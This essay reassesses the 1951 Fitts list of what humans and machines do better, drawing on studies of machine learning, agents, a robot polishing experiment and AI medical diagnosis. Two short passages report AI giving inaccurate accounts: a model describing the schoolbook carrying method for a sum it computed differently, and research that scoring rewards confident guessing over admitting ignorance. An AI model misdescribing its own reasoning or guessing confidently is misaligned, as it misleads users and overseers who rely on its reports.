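# Lists of what humans and machines do better, reconsidered for machine learning

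## The 1951 list and what machine learning changed

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a system, which parts of a job a person will do and which parts a machine will do. Spell checking in a word processor is a small example. The software finds and underlines possible misspellings, and the writer decides whether each one is a mistake and picks a replacement. The designers could instead have let the software change the words on its own, as many phone keyboards do, or left the searching to the writer as well. Automatic correction saves the writer time, but it sometimes replaces a surname with a common noun.

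*Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), a textbook chapter that uses the same example, describes three strategies for dividing tasks between people and machines. Designers can automate everything a machine can do, which leaves people with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. They can look for the most economical division, which requires an accurate model that they seldom have. Or they can give each task to whichever is better at it, which requires knowing what each does better. A capability list is meant to supply that knowledge by recording, for each kind of ability, whether humans or machines are better. The best-known list dates from 1951.

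### The eleven statements

In March 1951 ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as their editor, delivered a research plan, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), to the American board in charge of developing that equipment. They had to guess what pilots and controllers would still be doing once the equipment became more automatic, and they thought it would help to know in general what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Their list, which later writers named the Fitts list, has eleven statements, six in favour of humans and five in favour of "present-day machines". The table paraphrases the statements and adds the plan's reason or example for each.

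| Better party | Ability | Ground or illustration in 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Detecting very faint light or sound | On a dark night the eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away |
| Humans | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle, dusty or clean |
| Humans | Improvising and using flexible procedures | People try many solutions to one problem; a machine tries only the kinds its designer planned |
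| Humans | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | People tie what they remember to what they already know, and can recall it years later |
| Humans | Reasoning inductively | Scientists form new principles from masses of data; nobody had built a machine that could |
| Humans | Exercising judgment | An experienced controller can handle an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar ones |
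| Machines | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Even in ideal conditions a person needs over a tenth of a second to start moving a control |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors, respond more uniformly and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing one task from memory before the next |
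| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | A machine can examine every deduction from a set of postulates and reject the invalid ones |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person at full mental stretch can attend to only one thing at a time |

Fitts and his co-authors described the list as a starting point, though read literally it amounts to a rule to automate the last five kinds of work and leave the first six to people. They prefaced it with the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and wrote that designers would need much more specific information before anyone could determine the best division of labour. They also admitted that some of what they had to offer about human limits was little better than informed opinion. Fitts was harsher in 1962, when he wrote that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make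 a list and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Designers and teachers kept using the 1951 list anyway. Hornbæk and colleagues print all eleven statements in an exercise that asks students to update them. In 2015, de Winter and Hancock reported in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* that people already considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, three of the six abilities the 1951 list had assigned to humans.

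### Programmed machines and learned machines

Many of the machines designers now work with differ in kind from those of 1951. This difference affects both the list's entries and the reasons behind them, so such reversals may reflect more than the ordinary ageing of a list about technology.

A person writes the rules that a programmed machine follows. A simple spell checker, for example, underlines any word that is not on its stored list. Its programmer can work out in advance what it will do with "recieve" or an unusual surname, because both results follow from that rule.

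Fitts and colleagues had machines of this sort in mind, and several of their arguments for human superiority depend on it. They wrote that a machine has only as much flexibility as its builders put in, and that people with judgment are needed to the extent that designers have failed to reduce the work to "logical, pre-set procedures". They thought machines were better at deduction, but even there somebody first had to build in the postulates. Fitts made the underlying assumption explicit in 1962. If psychologists understood how a person performs some function, he argued, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that did it as well or better. On this account, a function that no machine can perform is one that nobody yet understands, so the human half of the list is largely a record of what psychology had failed to explain.

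With machine learning, people can build an ability into a machine without being able to state the rule behind it, because an automatic procedure fits the machine's behaviour to data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI. Developers start with layers of simple processing nodes, linked from one layer to the next by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. They then feed in examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and the model has to predict the next word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. Afterwards the developers refine the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a check confirms as correct.

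No one writes a spelling rule at any point in this process, but the finished model will correct "recieve". It can also catch "their" where the writer meant "there", which the word-list checker misses because both words are on its list.

The old argument for some of the human entries therefore no longer holds. Improvisation was listed as human on the premise that a machine could be only as flexible as its designer had planned. That premise has failed, but whether machines now improvise well still needs testing. The clearest case is induction, which in the 1951 list meant forming new principles from masses of empirical data. Training is a procedure for extracting regularities from masses of data. Regularities in a set of weights may not deserve to be called principles, but induction can no longer be listed as human on the ground that no machine does anything like it.

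The machine entries are less secure too, though this is easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path computed a rough approximation of the sum while a parallel path determined the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Nobody designed this method, and when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. A calculating machine of 1951 was dependable at sums because it executed a rule that is correct for every pair of numbers, whereas a method that a model has learned from text comes with no such guarantee. Developers can connect the model to a calculator, but then a programmed machine is doing the sum. The word "machine" in the list now covers both programmed machines and trained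 models, and what is true of one may be false of the other.

The word-list checker and a language model also differ in how people find out what they can do. For the checker, reading the rule is enough. A language model has no readable rule, and Anthropic concedes that its developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. They have to measure ability task by task, and the results are uneven in ways that a person's usually are not, a pattern usually called jaggedness. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Newer models may well have overcome any one of those failures, and because developers go on refining models after release, a printed list can go out of date. But even on the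 day of printing, an entry as broad as "perceiving patterns" would group tasks that a model does very well with tasks that the same model does very badly.

None of this touches every line. A motor is still stronger than an arm, whoever or whatever wrote the software that controls it.

### Better alone and better together

Each of the eleven statements compares a person and a machine that work separately. What it records is an absolute advantage: one party produces more or better output than the other from the same input. (Comparative advantage, which concerns how much other output each party gives up, can lead to a different division.) How well the two perform as a team is a further question, and researchers use two standards for it. Write *H* for the score of the person alone, *M* for the machine alone and *T* for the two together:

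- Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than without it: *T* > *H*.
- Complementarity means that the team does better than the better of the two alone: *T* > max(*H*, *M*).

A team can easily meet the weaker standard and miss the stronger one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which calls complementarity "synergy", describes an experiment in which participants had to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, people who saw the AI's prediction 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

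The same experimenters repeated the experiment with photographs of birds. The AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine's answer over their own. The two cases fit this hypothesis but cannot establish it.

A capability list records who does each task better alone, and these two results show that this is not always enough to assign the task well. A designer who gives each task to the better party would give the hotel reviews to the AI and get 73%, the best result available. The same designer would give the bird photographs to people and get 81%, although people and the AI could reach 90% together.

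Many experiments cannot show whether a team of a person and an AI does worse than the AI alone, because they compare people with and without the tool and never test the tool by itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated and regularly updated synthesis of experiments on generative AI, includes 1,955 comparisons between a team and a person alone. Only 171 of them also had a score for the AI alone. On average, the teams did better than the unaided people, but where the AI's own score was available, they did worse than the better of the person and the AI. Augmentation, meaning improvement over the unaided person, can still be the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because a person will take part whatever the scores are.

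### Five views on what to do with the list

Researchers and designers disagree about how to divide work now that many machines learn, and their positions come down to five:

- The list still works, provided that someone moves entries from one column to the other as machines improve.
- Fitts and his co-authors wrote for cockpits and control rooms, so knowledge work and organisational decisions need new lists with other abilities on them.
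- Work should go by comparative advantage, with each party taking the tasks for which it gives up the least other output, even if the machine is better at all of them.
- Ability is the wrong basis for the division, because handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains for the person, and a comparison of the two in isolation leaves that change out.
- Any division holds only for the model on which someone has tested it, so designers have to measure again, and if necessary redraw the line, at every release.

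## The view that the list still works once it is brought up to date

The least disruptive response to machine learning is to keep the 1951 list and correct it. People who favour this can treat the list as a rule, which assigns each function to whichever party performs it better, plus data, which are the eleven statements. When a machine overtakes people at recognising cars in bad light, someone moves that entry to the other column and the rule stays the same.

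Researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came close to this position when they asked whether the agency's guidance on function allocation had become outdated. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) screened 8,729 publications and kept 123 that had appeared since 1983. Few of these mentioned the Fitts list by name, but its influence was easy to see in how they matched tasks to the strengths of humans and machines. The researchers write that the two-column heuristic may have no role left as more tasks could go to either humans or machines. Yet they conclude that designers can still start from what each does well and badly.

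Dickerson is less hesitant in slides also titled *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, arguing that more capable AI would change the distribution of tasks but that the framework could remain the same. The slides include a new two-column list for data analysis with an AI that writes code. The AI writes the Python, draws on the internet for possible approaches, spots syntax errors and optimises the code in repeated passes. The person sets the analytical strategy, evaluates the code and its outputs, works out how to verify them and understands what the results mean. Coding agents can already run and test what they write, so evaluating code does not clearly belong in the human column, but a defender of the list would simply move it to the AI column.

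### A theory of what people automate

The human-factors researchers de Winter and Dodou made the most developed defence of this view in the early 2010s. They treated the eleven-line list as a scientific theory that explains or predicts which functions people hand over to machines, and did not claim that an engineer could design a cockpit from it. The theory's central claim is that people automate a function when a machine surpasses them at it, and otherwise keep doing it themselves.

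Reading the list as a theory of what people automate answers the common complaint that it gives designers too little to work with. A theory of supply and demand can explain prices even if a shopkeeper can't use it to decide what to charge. Read this way, the list has to be tested against what people have in fact automated, whether or not the results were good.

De Winter and Dodou judged the list by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their own models:

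- Plausibility: are the assumptions believable?
- Explanatory adequacy: is the explanation reasonable and consistent with what people already know?
- Interpretability: do the theory and its parts make sense?
- Simplicity: does it capture the phenomenon in the least complicated way?
- Descriptive adequacy: does it fit the data that researchers have observed?
- Generalisability: does it predict data that nobody has observed yet?

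They concluded that the list meets all six, while granting that some of the eleven statements might no longer hold.

Plausibility looks the hardest to defend, because the list omits motivation, fatigue, training, differences between individuals and the organisation around the job. It also has no place for tasks that humans and machines do equally well. De Winter and Dodou answered that including everything does not make a theory better. They pointed to a model that timed in-car messages by calculating the driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road. Its estimates were precise, but De Winter and Dodou doubted that they would hold outside the laboratory. They thought it was enough that the list had identified the main reason for automation, which is performance, meaning precision, power, speed and cost.

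That assumption still holds for machine learning, because firms still buy machines that do a job better or more cheaply. But counting low cost as good performance is a broad definition of performance. A telephone menu can serve callers worse than a clerk does and still replace the clerk because it is cheap. Once cost counts, "the machine is better at it" comes close to meaning "someone found it worth buying", and the regularity becomes hard to contradict.

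The list's explanatory adequacy is now weaker for the human column than for the machine column. De Winter and Dodou noted that the eleven statements are consistent with one another and rest on what psychologists knew about overload, boredom, inattention and short-term memory. Those are facts about people, so they still support the machine column. Critics had objected that anyone who can describe a human ability exactly enough to compare it with a machine's can also mechanise it, so the comparison leads to replacing the person. De Winter and Dodou replied that the 1951 list already reserved for people some abilities, such as induction, that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. That defence of the human column fails for trained models, because engineers can build them without any such description.

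The list is still simple, since anyone can read it in a minute, but its interpretability is harder to defend. De Winter and Dodou cited an even shorter version from the 1960s, in which people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. That description fits a spell checker that works from a word list, but not a language model, which will attempt almost any request and may answer the same question differently when asked twice.

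As evidence of descriptive adequacy, de Winter and Dodou used aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly gathered data and ran automatic controls while people diagnosed, planned and decided. Driving has since become a harder case. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, mention Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which since early 2024 has run on an end-to-end neural network, a single trained system that turns camera images into steering. Perceiving the road and responding to the unexpected are on the human side of the 1951 list, but the machine did both over billions of kilometres while a person behind the wheel supervised. This is consistent with the regularity if the network drives better than people do. But the need for supervision suggests that the machine was given the function before anyone had established that it drives better, in which case the theory has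 the order of events wrong.

In the reactor literature, nearly all the reviewed papers that discussed how to keep people involved recommended that humans retain authority over decisions. Dickerson and colleagues attribute this to machines' present inability to develop and exercise judgment. This appears to give the list more support, but testing a theory of what people automate requires records of what designers did, not recommendations. Authors may also want a human decision-maker for accountability, regardless of ability.

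Machine learning most weakens the list's claim to generalisability. De Winter and Dodou thought that the list applied across physical and mental work and, "more arguably", across time. They acknowledged that machine learning had already brought induction to computers, that statistical prediction was competing with human judgment, and that machines had surpassed people, in some circumstances, at chess, face recognition and lip-reading. But they argued that the list still held because people in highly automated systems kept track of the larger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. They expected pilots to stay important for the foreseeable future. That may well prove right, but their argument relied on those three abilities from the list, and trained models now compete with people in all of them.

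### What people believed in 2015

De Winter's later research weakened one of the three. In 2015 de Winter and Hancock presented the eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 crowdsourced respondents from 103 countries, who chose for each one whether humans surpassed machines or machines surpassed humans. Respondents reversed three of the entries that favored humans, including perception.

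A poll of this kind measures beliefs about ability, since nobody in it had to detect a faint light or recall a fact from years before. A respondent who said machines have the better long-term memory may have been thinking of a hard disk, which stores a great deal but does not by itself pick out the relevant item at the right moment. The 1951 entry required both storage and recall. A choice between two answers also does not show how large the respondent thought the gap was, or under what conditions they thought it held.

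Beliefs about machines are somewhat relevant to a theory of what people automate, since engineers hand over functions based on what they think machines can do, and the students were likely to become engineers. But the respondents only compared abilities and did not divide any work, so the poll cannot show that a change of opinion changes how people allocate work.

De Winter and Hancock added that, on a closer reading, the 1951 report had anticipated some of the disagreements. This is to the credit of Fitts and his co-authors, but it also makes the list harder to test, because when an entry fails, a defender can cite the accompanying qualification and still count the report as right.

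### An experiment with a polishing robot

Many designers still use the list as a procedure, and they need to know whether a system works better when its tasks are divided according to the list than when they are divided some other way. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a task modelled on blending, which is grinding and polishing damage out of a surface such as an aircraft fan blade.

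Their 26 participants stood at a horizontal screen under a transparent plate and used a rotary tool on the end of a robot arm fitted with handlebars. Black rectangles on the screen represented damage. Pressing the tool on a rectangle made it fade, and more force made it fade faster, between a minimum of 5 newtons and a maximum of 40. Pressing where there was no damage, or none left, created new damage in red, which Mol and colleagues call overblending. Participants had to clear three rectangles as fast as they could with as little overblending as possible.

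The task has two parts, positioning the tool and applying force, so there are four ways to divide it between a person and a robot. Every participant did five trials of each, and the experimenters varied the order to balance out practice and fatigue. When the robot did both parts, the person supervised and pressed a button if the tool strayed. The experimenters had programmed the robot to stray at set points so that the supervisor had something to do.

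| | Person does both | Person positions, robot presses | Robot positions, person presses | Robot does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time, median seconds | 110.0 | 112.9 | 109.3 | 90.7 |
| Overblending, median points | 0 | 21 | 12,368 | 5,269 |
| Usefulness, mean rating from −2 to 2 | 0.18 | 1.04 | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Frustration, median from 0 to 100 | 24 | 29 | 66 | 10 |
| Participant's own autonomy, median from 1 to 21 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

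Mol and colleagues had predicted that people should position and the robot should press, and this was clearly the better of the two mixed arrangements. Participants caused significantly less overblending, found the arrangement more useful and less frustrating, and felt more in control. The median damage in the reverse arrangement was 12,368 points, equivalent to ruining about 124 sound pixels, since a pixel holds at most 100 points. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in completion time. Mol and colleagues take the results as strong support for the principle behind the Fitts list.

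The 1951 list includes applying great force smoothly and precisely among the things machines do better, so by the list the machine should do the pressing. The list doesn't mention positioning a tool. Mol and colleagues assign positioning to the person because of human perception, judgment and adaptability, but they also credit machines with precise repetitive movement, and by that reasoning the robot should do both parts. The list is therefore a reason to reject only the two arrangements in which the person presses, and it gives no basis for choosing between the other two.

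Only one of those two disfavoured arrangements did badly. The other, in which the person did everything by hand, was as fast as the arrangement Mol and colleagues favoured, and its overblending was no worse. Giving the robot the function that the list most plainly assigns to machines did not improve measured performance, so the pair fell short even of augmentation. Physical strain and how much people liked the work did improve, but the list covers neither. A defender could reply that strain affects performance over a full shift, when a tired worker slows down or makes mistakes, an effect that five short trials could not have detected.

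When the robot did both parts, the task took about 20 seconds less than in any other arrangement. The experimenters had intended this when they tuned the robot to work close to the limits of human speed. They write that this arrangement also had the least overblending, but the medians do not show this, and the robot's damage score is hard to interpret anyway because they had programmed it to make errors.

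The sample was also small and mostly male, the task was an abstraction, and the autonomy scores come from a new questionnaire that nobody has fully validated. A more important limitation here is that the robot followed a path the experimenters had programmed, with fixed rules for going back over missed spots. The experiment is a modern test of the list on the kind of machine Fitts and his co-authors wrote it for, so it doesn't show how well the list works for machines that learn.

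### What would count against an updated list

Some human-factors researchers prefer to study a workplace as a system of interacting parts, and a few, such as Dekker and Woods, would stop dividing work by ability altogether. De Winter and Eisma, who defend the list, object to colleagues who reject it by reflex, and warn that systems thinking can reach a point where "everything relates to everything and nothing is empirically testable". De Winter and Dodou had earlier complained that such theories are hard to falsify and never settle whether to automate a given function.

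The rule that each job goes to whichever party does it better is hard to test if the list's keepers judge who is better by looking at who already does the job, because the rule is then circular. The 1951 list puts recognising patterns, which passport checks require, on the human side. If border agencies install face-recognition gates, the keepers move the entry to the machine side, and the rule holds. If the gates fail and the officers return, the entry stays on the human side, and the rule still holds. Since the rule fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it.

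De Winter and Eisma expect that within five to ten years generative AI will extensively support or even replace the work of office workers, designers and academics. The rule is compatible with that outcome and with its opposite. The list does not indicate which entry will move next, or when, although a defender might predict more moves from human to machine because all three reversals in the 2015 poll went that way. Fitts described the human column as a record of what psychologists could not yet explain, but that description gives no order in which the explanations should arrive.

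The original list was easier to refute than an updated one because it was dated and published eleven comparisons that later machines could overturn. Whoever updates it can make the new list refutable too by naming the system, measuring it and a group of people on a stated task, and publishing the result before anyone decides who will do the work. The theory then makes a prediction about that decision, and the prediction can turn out to be false.

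But such entries are narrow. "Perceiving patterns of light or sound" would become something like "matching a traveller's face to a passport photograph, with this software, in this light", and a useful list would need hundreds of such entries, each of which would eventually go out of date. De Winter and Dodou preferred the Fitts list to its more detailed successors because it was short and applied widely. Because the abilities of current models are so uneven, it is hard to see how an updated list could be testable and still be that simple and general.

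## The eleven items checked against current machines

Most of the 1951 entries are too broad to test as written, but we now have evidence that bears on all of them. The table gives a verdict for each. "Reversed" means the party that the list rated worse now does better, and "split" means the answer depends on the task or the kind of machine. "Badly posed" means the entry covers something on which the abilities of humans and machines can't be compared.

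| Ability | Better in 1951 | Verdict now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Humans | Reversed | Instruments register single photons |
| Perceiving patterns | Humans | Split | Machines match people in familiar conditions and do worse in unusual ones |
| Improvising | Humans | Split | Software agents find their own way round obstacles, but long runs can go off course |
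| Storing a great deal and recalling the relevant part | Humans | Split | Language models hold more facts than any person, and also invent facts |
| Reasoning inductively | Humans | Split | Machines lead with masses of data, people with few examples |
| Exercising judgment | Humans | Badly posed | Estimating, choosing goals and answering for the result are separate matters |
| Responding quickly and applying force | Machines | Unchanged | Motors and programmed controllers still do this best |
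| Performing routine tasks | Machines | Split | Programmed machines repeat themselves exactly; language models often do not |
| Storing briefly and erasing completely | Machines | Split | A conversation is easy to delete, but training data is not |
| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | Unchanged | Machines now find proofs as well as check them, though models alone are unreliable at sums |
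| Doing many things at once | Machines | Unchanged | One model can run as thousands of copies |

Such comparisons depend heavily on which people took part and what help they had, and companies often test their own systems. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of where AI has passed expert baselines, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) therefore put most trust in results that outsiders graded or audited, or that came from newly written problems.

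### Faint signals and patterns

Machines can now detect fainter light and sound than people can, which reverses the original entry, but machine learning had almost no part in the change. A person with dark-adapted eyes needs roughly 50 to 150 photons at the surface of the eye to see a flash, while laboratory detectors register single photons. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that the ear was far more efficient at low energies than any microphone of their day. The quietest measuring microphones now pick up sounds below the threshold of human hearing. Machines have overtaken people only in sensitivity. A photon counter can't tell a match from a distant headlamp, because that requires the ability in the next entry.

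Whether machines now perceive patterns better than people depends on the conditions. In ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, a system matches the main object in a photograph to one of a thousand categories, usually with five guesses. Leading systems do at least as well as people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI measurements. The human error rate used for comparison, about 5%, comes mostly from one researcher who practised on the categories first. More than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, so the figure partly reflects how well a person can learn to tell breeds apart. Speech recognition reached a similar point in 2016, when a Microsoft system and professional transcribers each got about 6% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations.

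The 1951 example, recognising one's own car, concerned recognition in varied conditions, which driverless taxis come closer to testing than ImageNet does. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's cars reached about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in 2025, and that Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides in China. On every trip, the car has to recognise vehicles and pedestrians from angles that nobody chose in advance.

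But these services have so far run in places with generally favourable weather, and people off-site can take over when necessary. The trip counts therefore show that machine perception is good enough for driving in conditions the operators chose. Researchers would have to compare accidents involving human and machine drivers on the same roads in the same weather to show that machine perception is better, and even that comparison would test braking and steering along with perception.

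A trained system gets its categories from examples, so it has little basis for recognizing a sign covered in snow or an object lying at an odd angle. It also struggles with some tasks that are ordinary for people. On one test in the same survey, the best model read analogue clocks correctly only half the time.

### Improvisation

Fitts and his co-authors illustrated human flexibility with the number of ways they could have written the same paragraph. Any language model can now rewrite a paragraph in a hundred ways, so that example no longer shows a human advantage. The more important part of the entry was that flexibility protects against breakdown when something unforeseen happens.

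The machines to test here are agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, using software tools and reading the result of each step before choosing the next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that break a goal into parts, run code, detect errors in the output and switch to new plans that nobody wrote in advance.

OSWorld measures something close to this with real tasks on ordinary computer programs, where a button may be missing or a file may be in the wrong format. Stanford HAI reports that agents' success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of people's. People complete only about 72% of the tasks, so placing an ability in the human column doesn't mean that a person always finds a way.

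In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had an AI agent manage four simulated medical emergencies under time pressure. They compared it with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with an expert emergency physician. The agent stabilised patients and solved complex cases while interpreting text, sound and images in real time. But simulated patients can deteriorate only in ways that someone has programmed, which limits how unexpected any obstacle can be.

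Agents have done worse on long tasks. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business in which every model tested had some runs that fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. The failures were not clearly related to how much text the model could hold. In a comparison on AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents can keep working for much longer.

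The two results suggest that improvisation consists of at least two abilities. One is getting past an immediate obstacle, such as an error message, which agents now do well. The other is recognising, many steps later, that the whole approach was wrong, which people have been better at. People are also still much better when the obstacle is physical. Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks.

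Flexible machines also have a drawback that the 1951 list did not need to cover. A machine that tried only its designer's solutions was limited, but the designer could list everything it might do in an emergency. No such list exists for an agent that devises its own solutions, so an air-traffic authority that used one to guard against unexpected events would have to accept that the agent might sometimes act in ways no one had foreseen.

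### Recall

Machines store more facts than people do. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search is little help. Margondai and colleagues report that experts who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 65% on questions in their own field, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The best model at the end of 2023 scored 39%, and within roughly a year the leading models had passed both human figures. The questions require reasoning as well as memory, but each expert covered only one science, while the models covered all three.

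The 1951 entry also required recalling the relevant part when it mattered. Unlike a filing cabinet, a language model that lacks a fact often makes up a plausible one. Margondai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalai and Vempala that explains why some of these errors are hard to avoid. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no general pattern, so the model can't work them out from other things it has learned. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has had little chance to learn it. A model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text will spread them over many plausible dates, so it will sometimes give a wrong one.

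The way developers score models can make this worse. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365, so on average it earns slightly more than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues later argued that training and evaluation of this kind reward confident guessing. A test that took away a point for each wrong answer would reverse the incentive.

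People misremember too. Margondai and colleagues maintain that human experts usually know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. This is plausible, but they cite no measurements of the experts to compare with those of the models. The contrast with programmed machines is clearer, because a database searched for a birthday it does not contain returns nothing. "Long-term storage" therefore now covers both a language model, which holds a great deal of information but may invent what it lacks, and a database, which holds only what someone entered but returns it unchanged. Connecting the model to the database reduces the problem, although the model still has to copy the right entry into its answer.

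### Induction

The 1951 claim that nobody had built a machine capable of induction held for about 25 years. King traces the history back to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s. It used examples of molecules and their mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into, to work out rules for interpreting new spectra. BACON, a later program, rediscovered well-known scientific laws by searching tables of measurements for constant ratios and products.

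Machines are now far better than people at some kinds of induction from large amounts of data. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, has produced structures for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had measured roughly 200,000 in about fifty years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaFold's structures are predictions, which it learned to make from the measured ones. But no person could use those measurements to predict a new protein's shape nearly as accurately.

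People do better than machines when examples are few. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to Margondai and colleagues, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. When researchers have limited models to the amount of text a child encounters, even systems built for the purpose have rarely matched models trained on the full amount. Comparing word counts overstates the child's advantage somewhat, since a child also learns from seeing, touching and being corrected. A trained language model can pick up a pattern from two or three examples in a request, but only because of its earlier training. On puzzles designed to make prior knowledge useless, people were still well ahead at the end of 2025.

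The 1951 list did not separate these abilities. Its definition fits the induction from masses of data that machines have since acquired, but its example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. Einstein did not get that idea by processing a large body of measurements; he did something closer to inventing a concept. King regards it as an unsolved problem how a machine can change the terms in which it represents a subject and form concepts that its designers did not specify. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein shapes without stating any principle of folding that a biochemist could write down.

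### Judgment

Medical diagnosis is a good test of judgment in the 1951 sense of drawing on similar cases to handle a new one. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency-department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

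*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the same test. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks for more information from a "gatekeeper", a language model that has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. For example, a request for a named blood test gets a result, but "blood work" is too vague. The physician or AI gets one attempt at a final diagnosis, which another model grades from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the treatment would be largely the same.

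MAI-DxO is a single language model playing five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the others for consistency.

In the 2025 version, physicians averaged only 20%. Margondai and colleagues objected that Microsoft chose extremely difficult cases, tested generalists and didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The October study addresses part of this objection. With references, the physicians scored 14 percentage points higher but still trailed the AI by 47 points, and the emergency cases were less exotic. However, the physicians still worked alone, while a hospital would normally refer such difficult cases to a specialist or a team.

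The simulation also leaves out much of a physician's work. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the vice president in charge of Microsoft AI's health unit criticised older, multiple-choice tests, saying "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". But each simulated case in the earlier version also began with a summary, backed by a file in which other physicians had already examined the patient and recorded their findings. In practice, a patient may forget or hide a symptom, and part of a physician's skill is noticing when this happens.

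Test results were also tidier than in a hospital, where they can be late, ambiguous or wrong. When someone ordered a test missing from the original file, the gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues chose this because answering "not available" had revealed which lines of inquiry were dead ends. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight, and concluded that none of them had given the diagnosis away. The journal's cases also all involve puzzling illnesses, so they cannot show how often a system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

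AI also outperformed physicians in a study of real patients, but by a smaller margin than in the simulation. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, working from patients' records, was correct or close to it in 67% of emergency-room cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The study used an older model and a different task, so the smaller gap does not measure how much the simulation exaggerates AI's advantage. Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, is meant to test MAI-DxO on people in emergency waiting rooms and compare its assessments with physicians'.

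All these results concern estimating which disease is most likely given some evidence, and which test would help most. The AI did better than generalist physicians at that part of judgment in both Microsoft's and OpenAI's cases. But judgment also includes choosing goals. In 2025 one setting of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time at an average estimated cost of $2,397 a case, and another was right 85.5% of the time at $7,184. The second setting therefore spent about $85,000 more for each additional correct diagnosis. A diagnostic score can't settle whether that is worth it, because the answer depends on how much harm the missed diagnoses would do and what else the hospital could buy with the money. MAI-DxO has a role for challenging expensive tests only because its designers decided that cost should matter.

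Science has the same division. King credits AI with superhuman ability in several parts of research but considers human scientists better at identifying questions that are both important and tractable. An AI can propose goals, and people may come to find its proposals good. But someone would have to decide what counts as important before scoring them, and people disagree about that for reasons other than lack of skill.

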